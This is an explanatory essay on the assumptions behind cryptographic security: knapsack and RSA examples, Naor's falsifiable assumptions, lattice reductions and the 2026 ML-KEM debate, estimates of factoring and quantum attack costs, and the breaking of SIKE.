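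Public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the recipient can decrypt it, also needs a trapdoor, a secret that makes the function easy to reverse. In RSA, the trapdoor is the pair of primes. Suppose the recipient picks 3 and 11 and publishes their product, 33. To send the number 5, the sender cubes it to get 125, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 26. The recipient raises 26 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 5. The recipient uses the primes to find the exponent 7. Multiplying it by the sender's exponent, 3, gives 21, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. An eavesdropper who cannot factor the published number has no known way to find the recipient's exponent.

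### The knapsack scheme

Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published one of the first public-key schemes in 1978 and based it on SUBSET SUM, an NP-hard problem closely related to PARTITION. The problem is to find numbers in a given list that add up to a given target. The recipient publishes a list, and the sender encrypts a string of bits by adding up the numbers in the positions where the string has a 1.

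The recipient needs a list for which working out which numbers make up a total is easy for them but hard for everyone else. They start with a private list in which each number exceeds the sum of all the earlier ones, such as 2, 3, 7, 15. Totals from this list are easy to break down. A total of 24 must include 15, because the other numbers add up to only 12. The remaining 9 must include 7, which leaves 2.

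To disguise the list, the recipient multiplies each number by 17 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 31. This gives the public list 3, 20, 26, 7. The message 1011 becomes 3 + 26 + 7 = 36. Multiplying by 11 undoes the multiplication by 17, since 17 × 11 = 187 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 31. The recipient therefore computes 36 × 11 = 396, takes the remainder, 24, and recovers the message 1011 from it.

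In 1982 Adi Shamir found a polynomial-time attack that breaks the basic scheme without solving SUBSET SUM in general. It looks for any multiplier and divisor that turn the public list into an easy one, even if they aren't the pair the recipient used. In the example, multiplying by 27 and taking remainders after division by 76 gives the easy list 5, 8, 18, 37. The ciphertext 36 becomes 60, which is 37 + 18 + 5, so the attacker reads 1011. Shamir showed how to find such a pair quickly, using the fact that the first few private numbers have to be small compared with the divisor.

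SUBSET SUM is still NP-hard, but Merkle and Hellman made their public lists by disguising easy ones. Such lists are a tiny and unusual share of all possible lists, and no theorem showed that they were as difficult to solve as the hard ones.

### Five possible worlds

Choosing a better NP-hard problem might not have helped. In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, and no one has proved that any of them isn't ours.

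| World | What is true in it | What a defender can do |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something close to it | Almost nothing that relies on hardness |
| Heuristica | NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average | Very little, because hard instances are themselves hard to find |
| Pessiland | Some NP problems are hard on average, but one-way functions do not exist | Generate hard instances, but not together with their solutions |
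| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption does not | Encrypt with a shared key and sign documents |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | Agree on a secret with a stranger over an open line |

In Heuristica and Pessiland, P differs from NP, but encryption with short keys is still impossible. Pessiland shows why the defender needs to know the solutions. Suppose a program could turn random coin tosses into a hard instance and its solution. The function from coin tosses to instances would then be one-way, because anyone who could reverse it could recover coin tosses that produce the instance, run the program again and read off a solution. Pessiland has no one-way functions, so no such program can exist there, even though it has hard problems.

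Lecture notes from MIT offer no hope of proving unconditionally that one-way functions exist, since such a proof would also settle P versus NP. They also list building key exchange from one-way functions as a famous open problem. Even a proof that one-way functions exist might therefore leave open whether key exchange is possible (Cryptomania) or not (Minicrypt).

### A claim that someone could refute

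Cryptographers therefore have to assume hardness, and they want to state the assumption so that anyone who finds it false can demonstrate that. To make this possible, Naor (2003) argues in *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges*, an assumption should specify the instance size n, the attacker's time limit t and a success probability ε. The assumption is then that no attacker who runs for time t succeeds on random instances of size n with probability greater than ε.

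Naor turns the assumption into a public contest. The designer or a prospective user of a scheme publishes a random challenge. Anyone who tries to solve it is called a falsifier, and a verification procedure checks the answer. If some attack refutes the assumption, a falsifier must be able to use that attack to solve the challenge almost always and in comparable time. A method that solves the challenges must also yield an attack that refutes the assumption.

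A false assumption can be hard to refute when attacks rarely succeed. Suppose the assumption is that attackers can factor at most one product in a million, and somebody finds a method that factors two in a million. The assumption is false, but if the challenge is a single random product, the method will almost certainly fail on it. Naor's solution is to publish a short rule that picks out a large set of products, and to accept the prime factors of any one of them. The falsifier can try the method on the whole set, and the verifier only has to check one answer.

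Naor grades assumptions by how much work the contest takes. Factoring is "efficiently falsifiable" because the challenge stays short and the answer quick to check even when ε is tiny. For the assumption behind RSA, the best challenge Naor could find is a list of about 1/ε instances, or about a trillion if ε is 2⁻⁴⁰. The claim that a signature scheme resists forgery is only "somewhat falsifiable", because an attacker may ask for signatures on messages of their choice before forging a new one, so the verifier has to run the attacker's program and answer its requests.

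Other assumptions fall outside all three grades. One is that anyone who can produce a certain kind of pair of numbers must know the secret exponent that connects them. To refute it, a critic would have to present a program that produces such pairs and show that no program of similar speed could extract the exponent from it, and Naor saw no clear way to do that.

### Breaking the scheme must solve the problem

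A hard problem protects a scheme only if every way of breaking the scheme would also solve the problem. Merkle and Hellman had the converse, that anyone who could solve SUBSET SUM could break their scheme. This left open whether an attacker could break it without solving SUBSET SUM.

Michael Rabin found a scheme in 1979 for which the useful implication holds. Breaking it means finding square roots modulo a product of two primes, that is, numbers whose squares leave a given remainder when divided by that product. Suppose someone has a program that does this for 77 and wants to use it to factor 77. They secretly pick 10, square it, and give the program 23, the remainder when 100 is divided by 77. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave this remainder (10, 32, 45 and 67), and the program can't determine which one they picked. If it returns 32, the difference from 10 is 22, which shares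 the factor 11 with 77. If it returns 45, the difference is 35, which shares the factor 7. The answers 10 and 67 don't help, so the person tries again with another number. Each attempt has an even chance of success, so a program that breaks Rabin's scheme can also be used to factor.

Nobody has found a reduction like this for RSA. Factoring the public number breaks RSA, but there may be an easier way to break it, so RSA needs an assumption of its own.

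Theorems of this kind are always conditional. In *On Cryptographic Assumptions*, remarks written for a 2013 workshop, Goldreich insisted that researchers say so each time by writing that they have a scheme "assuming A", as complexity theorists do with results that depend on P ≠ NP. He accepted that practitioners need more, because a practical assumption also has to specify a key size and the cost of computing at a particular time.

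Goldreich was stricter about proofs that treat a hash function, which scrambles data into a short string, as a perfectly random function. He called such a proof a sanity check. A design that fails under this idealisation is certainly bad, but one that passes may still be insecure with a real hash function.

### Simple, independent and long attacked

A reduction is also useless if its assumption merely restates its conclusion. Naor's paper opens with a cryptographer, Alice, who proves her new signature scheme secure by assuming that nobody can do something very similar to forging its signatures. Requiring assumptions to be falsifiable does not rule this out, because "this signature scheme is secure" is itself somewhat falsifiable.

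Goldwasser and Kalai (2015) wrote *Cryptographic Assumptions* in response to a sharp rise in new assumptions that were complicated and hard to separate from the schemes that used them. Their main principle is that an assumption should be independent of the construction it supports. They favour two forms of assumption. In a search assumption, such as factoring, the attacker receives an instance drawn from a distribution that is easy to sample and must find an answer that is easy to check. In a decision assumption, the attacker must tell samples from two such distributions apart. The attacker cannot question the person defending the scheme in either form, so the problem can be understood without knowing the scheme.

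This independence also affects how much testing an assumption receives. Mathematicians worked on factoring long before anyone used it for encryption, and every scheme based on it gives people another reason to try to solve it. If an assumption was invented for one scheme, its inventor may be the only person who has studied it.

AES, the standard for encryption with a shared key, is the world's most widely used cipher, yet it does not meet this demand. Naor pointed out that AES is several orders of magnitude faster than ciphers based on factoring, but does not seem to rest on any assumption simpler than "this scheme is secure". People trust it because specialists have attacked it publicly since the late 1990s without finding a practical break. A long public record can evidently make up for the lack of a simple underlying problem, but Alice's scheme has neither such a record nor such a problem.

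### Guarantees from the worst case

A simple and famous problem may still be easy to solve for the instances that a key generator produces. For some problems, cryptographers can rule this out with a worst-case-to-average-case reduction, which shows that anyone who could solve random instances could solve every instance.

In the discrete logarithm problem, no instance can be much harder than a random one, because any instance can be turned into a random one whose solution reveals the original's. The task is to find an exponent s, given the remainder of 2ˢ divided by, say, 11. Suppose the remainder is 9 and this instance is exceptionally hard. We can choose a random exponent, such as 7, and multiply 9 by the remainder of 2⁷, which is also 7. The product, 63, leaves a remainder of 8, which is a random instance. A solver for random instances returns the exponent 3, because 2³ = 8. Subtracting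 7 gives −4, which is equivalent to 6 because the remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every ten steps. This is the correct exponent, since 2⁶ = 64 leaves a remainder of 9.

Miklós Ajtai found a different kind of reduction in 1996, for lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points formed by all whole-number combinations of a given set of arrows. In hundreds of dimensions, nobody knows an efficient way to find a grid point close to the origin if the arrows are long and nearly parallel. *A Tutorial Introduction to Lattice-based Cryptography and Homomorphic Encryption* (2022) credits Ajtai with the first worst-case-to-average-case reduction useful to cryptography. He showed that an algorithm that solves random instances of the short integer solution problem could be used to solve three lattice problems on every lattice. The short integer solution problem is to find small whole-number multipliers,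 not all zero, that make a list of random vectors add up to zero modulo a given number.

In 2005 Oded Regev introduced learning with errors (LWE), which now underlies much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. In a small example, the secret is the pair (3, 5), and only remainders after division by 17 are kept. Since 4 × 3 + 7 × 5 = 47, the exact remainder is 13, but the defender adds an error of 1 and publishes 14. Since 10 × 3 + 2 × 5 = 40, the exact remainder is 6, but the defender adds an error of −1 and publishes 5. An attacker who treats the published equations 4x + 7y = 14 and 10x + 2y = 5 as exact gets x = 13 and y = 14 instead of 3 and 5. With hundreds of unknowns, no known method recovers the secret efficiently, however many such equations the defender publishes.

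Regev proved that an efficient solver for random LWE instances would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for certain problems on every lattice. *On the Lattice Smoothing Parameter Problem* (2014) states the result for one of them, finding the nearest lattice point to a target known to lie close to the lattice. Chris Peikert's 2009 version needs no quantum computer, but the equations must use remainders modulo an enormous number, at least 2^(n/2) for n unknowns. Regev also proved that if LWE is hard, it yields secure public-key encryption, a result cited in *Lattice Problems Beyond Polynomial Time* (2022). Together, Regev's proofs base the security of a working scheme on the difficulty of these problems on the hardest lattices.

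The chain depends on the unproven assumption that lattice problems are hard for quantum computers on at least some lattices. It also concerns approximate versions of these problems, which accept answers that are worse than the best one by a factor that grows with the dimension. Nobody has shown that these versions are NP-hard, and complexity theorists have good reason to think they are not. This is consistent with Bogdanov and Trevisan's result that reductions of this kind are unlikely to exist for NP-complete problems.

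Avoiding quantum computation can make a reduction much weaker. *Classical Hardness of Learning with Errors* (2013) gives a reduction that needs neither quantum computation nor an enormous modulus, but the reduction loses quadratically in the dimension. Leaving constants aside, it shows only that LWE with 1,024 unknowns is at least as hard as lattice problems in 32 dimensions, which a laptop can solve.

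### Do the guarantees reach real keys?

The practical importance of these theorems came into dispute in June 2026, when an internet standards body was voting on whether to endorse using ML-KEM alone, without the older elliptic-curve method as a second layer. ML-KEM is a US government standard for agreeing on secret keys. It relies on Module-LWE, a variant of LWE with extra structure that keeps the keys small. One supporter argued that Module-LWE had a worst-case-to-average-case reduction, "granted, an asymptotic" one.

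The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein answered the next day in *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), on his cr.yp.to blog. An asymptotic theorem describes what happens as the dimension grows without limit, but ML-KEM's dimension is at most 1,024. According to Bernstein, nobody has a worst-case-to-average-case reduction for lattices that small. He reported that Peikert claimed in 2021 that dimension 1,460 was enough, and that in 2023 Joel Gärtner traced this claim to a confusion between an approximate and an exact lattice problem. Gärtner then worked out a complete proof and tried to minimize the dimension, but could not get it down to anywhere near 10,000. The theorem therefore applies to a much larger cryptosystem than ML-KEM. The separate proof that connects ML-KEM to Module-LWE also loses security, by an amount its designers did not state.

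Bernstein's other objection is that the worst-case problem may be easy. A 2012 paper by Vadim Lyubashevsky, Peikert and Regev claimed strong guarantees for another structured variant, ring-LWE, assuming that problems on "ideal" lattices are hard in the worst case. Researchers have since found a quantum polynomial-time attack on a well-known 2009 encryption scheme based on such lattices, though the analysis of its speed depends on a conjecture in number theory. The attack makes the 2012 guarantees a much weaker reason to trust ring-LWE, though it does not break ring-LWE itself.

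Supporters of ML-KEM can reply that their case does not depend on the worst-case theorem. In March, before Bernstein's post, PQShield (2026), a company that sells post-quantum cryptography, published an analysis based on how much computation the best known attacks are estimated to need. It concluded that, by conservative estimates, every version of ML-KEM meets or exceeds its intended security level. PQShield accepted that the proof connecting the scheme to its lattice problem is looser against quantum attackers, but considered it sufficient. It also found that attacks exploiting the structure of ML-KEM's lattices do no better than general ones. A month earlier, *On the Concrete Hardness Gap Between MLWE and LWE* (Ogilvie, 2026) had reached a different conclusion on structure, presenting attacks that use symmetries in common forms of Module-LWE to beat the best corresponding attack on plain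 LWE. Bernstein estimates the saving against ML-KEM at a few bits, which means the attacker's work is halved a few times.

Daniele Micciancio and Regev gave an older defence in a 2009 survey, writing that a worst-case reduction assures designers that a scheme has no fundamental flaw, while the best known attacks usually determine the key size. This seems the right way to read the theorems. Shamir's attack on the knapsack scheme worked because the scheme's keys had a hidden structure that no increase in size would remove. Ajtai's and Regev's reductions make a similar weakness unlikely for the random problems they cover, but they don't establish whether dimension 1,024 is large enough.

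### Belief and hope

Bernstein and his opponents agree that no one has proved ML-KEM secure, and the same is true of RSA and AES. In *Anomalous Look at Provable Security*, Wikström (2019) wrote that cryptographic assumptions are "poorly supported by evidence" compared with those of the natural sciences. He split the usual argument for a key size into three parts. The first is a forecast that no computer will manage T steps within the next Y years, and the second is an estimate of the chance that anyone will find an algorithm that needs only T steps. The third, the only mathematical part, is a proof that breaking the scheme would provide such an algorithm.

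Wikström also doubted that people who break an assumption will always share the method. He imagined an attacker who learns to factor large numbers and publicly proves that she can either factor or solve a central lattice problem, without revealing which. Cryptographers know how to construct such proofs. Everyone who relies on lattices would then have reason to worry, even though their assumption may be true. A partial remedy is to combine schemes based on unrelated problems so that an attacker has to break them all. Bernstein recommends keeping the elliptic-curve layer alongside ML-KEM for a similar reason.

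This kind of belief differs from hope because outsiders know exactly what would prove it wrong and have strong reasons to look for it. In August 2026 Daniel Simon, whose work in the 1990s had led to the quantum algorithm for factoring, announced an efficient quantum solution to a problem about hidden shifts between quantum states. Regev had shown years earlier that LWE reduces to this problem, so the algorithm in Simon (2026), *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem*, would have solved LWE as well if it had been correct. Before then, the reduction had not helped attackers. Bai, Jangir and colleagues note in *A quasi-polynomial time quantum algorithm for the extrapolated dihedral coset problem* that combining it with the previous quantum algorithm was no better than a classical attack.

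*Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that specialists checking the draft together in public found a gap in one of its central lemmas within days. On 15 August, twelve days after Simon submitted the paper, *The ePrint:2026/1591 Quantum Algorithm Does Not Solve DCP* (Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry, 2026) proved that no repair to the analysis could make the algorithm work. Gupte and her co-authors also released a computer-checkable version of the proof. Bernstein (2026) summarised the result as a lower bound of 2^(n/9), which is exponential, on the computation needed per unit of success probability. Simon posted a revised version in October, and Gupte and her co-authors have not withdrawn their result. Their theorem covers a broad class of similar algorithms, but a quantum algorithm of another kind could still solve LWE.

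## How is an attacker's budget put into numbers?

Anyone choosing a key length needs to know how much work an attack takes and how much work an attacker can do. Theorems about what happens as n grows don't provide either amount, so cryptographers also make concrete security claims. These have the same form as Naor's assumptions, that no attacker with running time t succeeds with probability above ε, with actual values for t and ε for a particular system at a particular size.

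If a cipher has a 128-bit key and no attack works better than guessing keys one at a time, an attacker who makes t guesses finds the key with probability t/2¹²⁸. With 2⁸⁸ guesses, the probability is one in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. The claim therefore also covers attackers who stop early and rely on luck.

### Bits of security

People usually shorten such claims to a single number. A system has n bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2ⁿ basic operations. The table shows how long that many operations would take on a machine that performs 10¹⁸ a second, roughly the speed of the fastest supercomputers.

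| Bits of security | Operations | Time at 10¹⁸ a second |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 18 seconds |
| 80 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 14 days |
| 88 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 10 years |
| 112 | 5.2 × 10³³ | 165 million years |
| 128 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 11 trillion years |

An attacker could have more computing power than a supercomputer provides. The world's Bitcoin miners together compute roughly 10²¹ hashes a second, using chips built only for hashing. An attacker who could guess keys at that rate would try 2⁸⁸ keys in about four days, but would need some 11 billion years to try 2¹²⁸.

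The US standards agency NIST defines its security categories by comparison instead of by counting operations. Breaking a category 1 scheme must take at least as much computation as finding a 128-bit AES key by search. Categories 3 and 5 use 192-bit and 256-bit AES keys, while categories 2 and 4 use the computation needed to find two inputs that give the same output under the hash functions SHA-256 and SHA-384. The three sizes of ML-KEM are designed for categories 1, 3 and 5.

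The comparison is useful because nobody knows how fast quantum computers will run. In theory, a quantum computer could find a 128-bit key in about 2⁶⁴ steps, but it would have to perform them one after another. At a microsecond per step, the search would take about 585,000 years, and splitting it among a million machines would make it only a thousand times faster.

### How 128 bits can become 88

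The figure of 128 bits applies when the attacker wants one particular key. Suppose 2⁴⁰ users each encrypt the same greeting under their own key, and an attacker stores the results in a sorted table of about 18 terabytes. Each time the attacker encrypts the greeting under a guessed key, a single lookup tests the guess against every user at once. The attacker should find somebody's key after about 2⁸⁸ guesses. Designers can prevent this by mixing a different random value into each user's encryption, or they can use longer keys.

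Attackers can share work across RSA keys too. In November 2026, AI agents at Google DeepMind, working with academic cryptographers, found a better way to factor many keys of the same length together. According to *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026), the method makes each additional 1,024-bit key about 30 times cheaper to factor, on average, than earlier techniques did.

A loose reduction also lowers the number of operations an attacker is guaranteed to need. Suppose a proof turns any attacker on a scheme into a solver for a hard problem, but the solver has to guess in advance which of 2⁴⁰ messages the attacker will break. The guess is right once in 2⁴⁰ tries, so the solver may have to run the attacker 2⁴⁰ times. If the problem takes 2¹²⁸ operations, the proof guarantees only that the attacker needs at least 2⁸⁸.

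An attack that needs so little computation may not exist, since the loss may come from a clumsy proof. But Bernstein reports on the cr.yp.to blog that he found a real attack in a gap of this sort in FrodoKEM, a lattice scheme with a reputation for caution. He says that if someone sends 2⁴⁰ ciphertexts to one public key in its smallest version, a large attack that is feasible today will decrypt one of them. The designers renamed that version "ephemeral FrodoKEM" and issued a revised one. Nobody has shown how to exploit the gap in ML-KEM's proof.

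### Pricing an attack on RSA

To estimate a budget, cryptographers take the best known algorithm, work out how much more computation it needs as the problem gets larger, and extrapolate from a computation that someone has completed. For factoring, the algorithm is the number field sieve, which *Cofactorization on Graphics Processing Units* describes as the asymptotically fastest publicly known method.

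The sieve looks for two numbers whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by N, the number to be factored, as in the attack that turns a breaker of Rabin's scheme into a factoring program. For N = 1,649, 41² leaves a remainder of 32 and 43² leaves 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 6,400, which is 80². The product of 41 and 43 leaves a remainder of 114, so 114² and 80² leave the same remainder. Their difference, 114 − 80 = 34, shares the factor 17 with N, and 1,649 = 17 × 97.

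Remainders such as 32 and 200 are useful because they are products of very small primes, so it is easy to find combinations that form a square. The number field sieve uses more elaborate arithmetic to produce its "relations", but it also collects a great many of them and then searches for a combination that gives squares.

The general number field sieve factors a number N in an estimated time of about e raised to the power 1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3), where ln is the natural logarithm. This time grows faster than any polynomial in the number of digits but much more slowly than the time needed to guess keys. Between 2,048 and 3,072 bits, an RSA key needs about 64 extra bits to double the attacker's work, while an AES key needs only one.

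The formula leaves out smaller terms that nobody can calculate precisely, so it is more reliable for comparing two key lengths than for estimating the work needed to break one. Those estimates come from public factoring records. In 2020 a team factored RSA-250, an 829-bit challenge number, in about 2,700 core-years, the equivalent of 2,700 processor cores running for a year.

That record stood until September 2026, when Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored the 862-bit RSA-260. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* reports that he used about 4,900 GPU-days, worth about $414,000, of which collecting relations took 3,813. The sieve produced 13.85 billion relations, 8.3 billion of them distinct. Lu used no new algorithm. AI coding agents helped him move an existing open-source program onto graphics chips, and by his estimate this made the collection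 of relations about ten times cheaper than the best publicly known performance. Emmanuel Thomé, who had worked on RSA-250, had expected RSA-260 to cost roughly three times as much, according to Hall, in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*

*RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reported the next record, the factorization of an 896-bit number. According to Freedom Bunker's *Germany Investigates Whether RSA-2048 Has Been Cracked* (2026), Steve Weis of Anthropic factored the number with help from Claude and up to 2,048 high-end graphics chips. On 1 December, the monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) still listed this as the largest public factorization. The site estimates that RSA-2048 is 35 billion times harder to factor.

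The sieve's formula gives the same ratio. Applying that ratio to Lu's bill gives a price of about $37 quadrillion for one RSA-2048 key, more than 300 times the annual output of the world economy. If engineers made the attack a thousand times cheaper, it would still cost about $37 trillion.

Even the running time of the sieve rests on unproven assumptions. In November 2026 Google published a proof by its AI system Cogentic that a factoring algorithm achieves the same kind of growth without such assumptions, but with a constant of 105 instead of 1.92, according to Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026). The proof still needed outside checking. If it is right, the advance is theoretical and has no bearing on RSA-2048, because at that size the formula gives about 10¹⁹²¹ steps, far more than the roughly 10³⁰⁸ needed to try every possible divisor.

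### A cheaper route than factoring

The price of factoring protects RSA only if an attacker has to factor. In autumn 2026, researchers at UC San Diego and Inria described a way to forge signatures without doing so. The attacker first needs temporary access to a service that applies the private key to any number it receives, without the usual padding (formatting data added before signing). After enough queries, the attacker can forge signatures offline. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* gives these costs:

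| RSA key length in bits | Operations to factor the key | Operations with the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2⁸⁰ | 2⁶⁵ |
| 2,048 | 2¹¹² | 2⁹⁰ |
| 3,072 | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹⁰⁵ |
| 4,096 | 2¹⁴⁴ | 2¹¹⁹ |

Most uses of RSA signatures apply padding and do not expose such a service. One exception is Privacy Pass, a protocol that lets people show they have passed a check without revealing who they are. According to Хакер's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026), forging its tokens would take about 2⁴³ queries, which is comparable to a day's traffic at Cloudflare, one of the companies that use the protocol. Most installations also change their keys regularly. An attacker's budget therefore has to include data and access, and a defender can limit both without making the computation harder.

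The same attack shows how imprecise bits of security can be. The researchers carried it out against a 1,024-bit key in about 1,380 core-years and estimated that factoring that key would take 500,000 to 1,000,000 core-years. On those figures, factoring takes between 360 and 720 times as much computation, but the bit counts, 80 for factoring and 65 for the attack, imply a ratio of nearly 33,000. An "operation" is evidently a different amount of work in each estimate, so a difference of five or six bits between two published figures may mean very little.

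Within weeks the price fell again. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that DeepMind's agents had cut the cost of forging signatures with 1,024-bit keys, but that keys of 2,048 bits or more remained secure.

### The shrinking quantum computer

Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm would factor RSA keys in polynomial time on a quantum computer, so the attacker's budget depends mainly on how large a machine the attack needs. Physical qubits, the components that store quantum information, make frequent errors, so engineers plan to combine many of them into each reliable "logical" qubit. In a simplified example, *Resource Estimation via Efficient Compilation of Key Quantum Primitives* (2026) allots 729 physical qubits to each of 4,096 logical ones, about three million in all.

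In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, Gidney and Ekerå (2019) estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take 20 million noisy qubits. They assumed a flat grid of superconducting qubits, one error per thousand operations and a microsecond for each round of error correction. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, Gidney (2025) kept those hardware assumptions but cut the estimate at least twentyfold, to under one million qubits running for less than a week. The new design needs about 1,400 logical qubits instead of 6,200, and packs some of them more densely. However, it performs 6.5 billion Toffoli gates instead of 2.7 billion. These are the resource-intensive three-qubit operations that do most of the arithmetic.

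The lower estimates from 2026 assume different machines. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) estimates that breaking RSA-2048 would take about 67,000 atomic qubits, or 102,000 if more of the work is done in parallel. Its authors own shares in a company developing quantum computers.

In October, *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Londe, 2026) estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take about 23,000 qubits and 3.14 days. Cat qubits are superconducting devices designed to make bit flips, one of the two main kinds of error, extremely rare. The estimate assumes that a qubit goes about 100 years without a bit flip. If one happens roughly every hour, the attack needs about 45,000 qubits. The French company Alice & Bob, whose researchers led the work, has so far reported an average of 44 minutes between bit flips, according to UA.News'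 *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days*. Nobody has built a working machine with 23,000 qubits of any kind.

A month later the gate count fell too. In *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (22 November 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues used a search guided by a large language model to redesign Gidney's circuit. Their main gain comes from looking up a table entry once for a batch of up to 24 primes, rather than once for each prime as Gidney's circuit does. One resulting design needs 0.98 billion Toffoli gates and 2,433 logical qubits, about 1,000 more qubits than Gidney's. The paper counts logical qubits, so it does not lower the estimated size of the physical machine required. Sharma and Lau independently shared lookups in the same way in *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026), saving 15% to 46% of the gates, depending on the number of qubits.

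All these figures are amounts that would be enough for an attacker. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) even gives a computer-checked proof that 6,190 logical qubits and 8.1 billion Toffoli gates are enough to factor an RSA-2048 key with probability at least 2/3, if the circuit is free of noise. Nobody has a comparable theorem about the minimum an attacker needs, which is the number a defender wants.

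### Why designers buy more than they need

The security margin is the gap between what the best known attack achieves and what would break the deployed system. If the best-funded plausible attacker can perform 2⁹⁵ operations and the best known attack takes 2¹²⁸, the margin is 33 bits. For a cipher like AES, specialists can also measure the margin in rounds of scrambling. The best attacks on the 128-bit version that are clearly faster than guessing break seven of its ten rounds.

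Much of the security margin covers foreseeable losses. Someone can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it decades later. If the price of computation halves every two years, a secret that must last 25 years loses about 12 bits of security. Attacks on many keys at once and loose reductions can remove up to 40 more bits in the examples above.

Algorithms also improve. Bernstein recalls that a 2010 paper proposed lattices of dimension 256 and estimated that breaking them would take about 2¹⁵⁰ operations. Later papers each took a few bits off that estimate, and together they made it far too high, which is why FrodoKEM uses much larger dimensions. Two more papers claimed speedups in late 2025.

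How much security margin a designer chooses depends partly on how much computation it adds. AES uses 14 rounds with a 256-bit key and 10 with a 128-bit key, so the longer key takes about 40% more work for 128 more bits of security. Doubling an RSA key from 2,048 to 4,096 bits makes signing roughly eight times slower and adds only 32 bits of security.

### Attacks nobody has published

A cost estimate covers only the attacks its authors know about. Bernstein calls reliance on "known" attacks a glaring error of risk management, because it means reacting to failures that have already happened. The estimates also usually leave out software flaws. The reference code for ML-KEM has needed three rounds of emergency patches against attacks that recover secrets from how long a computation takes. Those attacks would have been just as dangerous if the underlying lattice problem had been a thousand times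 harder.

Defenders of the practice accept that the estimates are incomplete and compensate with margin, monitoring and larger keys. Public factoring records are part of the monitoring. Nadia Heninger, a member of the RSA-250 team, told SciTechDaily that regular records are needed to update key-size recommendations. This approach has worked reasonably well while attacks have improved gradually. RSA users moved from 1,024-bit to 2,048-bit keys long before anyone could publicly factor a 1,024-bit key.

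Larger keys help much less against an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly with key length. IlSoftware.it's *L'AI ha davvero violato RSA?* describes a hypothetical factoring method that takes n¹⁰ operations for an n-bit key. RSA-2048 would still take 41 million years to break at 10¹⁸ operations a second, and its security would drop only from 112 bits to 110. But a 15,360-bit key, which NIST rates at 256 bits, would drop to about 139.

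Shor's algorithm would have that effect if someone built a large enough quantum computer to run it. By Gidney's figures, going from a 2,048-bit to a 4,096-bit RSA key roughly doubles the logical qubits an attacker needs and multiplies the gates by six. Signing takes the defender about eight times as long, so the defender's work grows about as fast as the attacker's.

In such a case the defender needs a scheme based on a different hard problem, preferably one already in place. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers formed in November 2026, recommended using the highest security level each application can support, combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, and designing systems so that any scheme can be replaced quickly. Replacing a broken scheme protects only messages sent afterwards, but a combination also protects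 earlier ones, as long as one of its schemes holds.

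## What happens when a trusted assumption proves weaker than believed?

Much of the evidence on what happens when an assumption proves weaker than believed comes from public contests run by NIST. In 2016 the agency asked cryptographers for schemes that could withstand quantum computers, and in 2022 it asked for more signature schemes. Anyone may attack the entries, and NIST reduces the number of candidates in rounds.

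### SIKE

SIKE was a method for agreeing on a secret key, based on a 2011 proposal by David Jao and Luca De Feo. Its designers submitted it to NIST's post-quantum cryptography standardization process in 2017, and NIST advanced it to the fourth round in July 2022.

The scheme used isogenies, which are maps from one elliptic curve to another. If the curves are junctions in an enormous network, the isogenies are the roads between them. Each party takes a secret walk from a public starting curve and publishes the curve where it ends. Each then repeats its own turns from the other's endpoint, and both arrive at the same curve, which becomes their shared secret. Repeating the turns from a different curve requires a common reference, so each party also publishes where its walk sent certain agreed points.

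Weeks after NIST's decision, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru showed how to use those points to recover the walk. In the smallest version, one party's walk has 137 steps with three choices at each, so there are about 2 × 10⁶⁵ possible walks. An attacker can use the published points and a theorem Ernst Kani proved in 1997 to test whether the first few steps of a guess are right, and so work out the walk a little at a time, in a few hundred tests.

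According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the attack took about an hour on a laptop. The largest version should have been as hard to break as a 256-bit AES key, but it was broken in less than a day, so longer keys could not have made the scheme secure. Its designers accepted the result and told people to stop using the scheme.

The breaking of SIKE did little harm to users. Google and Cloudflare had tried it on live web traffic in 2019, but they combined it with an elliptic-curve method, so breaking SIKE alone does not expose that traffic. NIST later chose another fourth-round entry, HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes. *HQC Announced as a 4th Round Selection* describes it as NIST's second key-agreement scheme, after ML-KEM.

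Nobody has shown that finding a path between two curves is easy without the extra points. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* still lists SQIsign, an isogeny scheme that does not publish those points. SQIsign's designers have even used Kani's theorem to make the scheme faster.

### HAWK's disguised grid

HAWK was a signature scheme, which lets anyone check that a message came from the holder of a private key. Its designers published it in December 2022 and entered it in NIST's contest six months later. By May 2026 it was the only lattice scheme among the nine remaining entries. It was fast, and its smaller version, HAWK-512, produced signatures of only 555 bytes.

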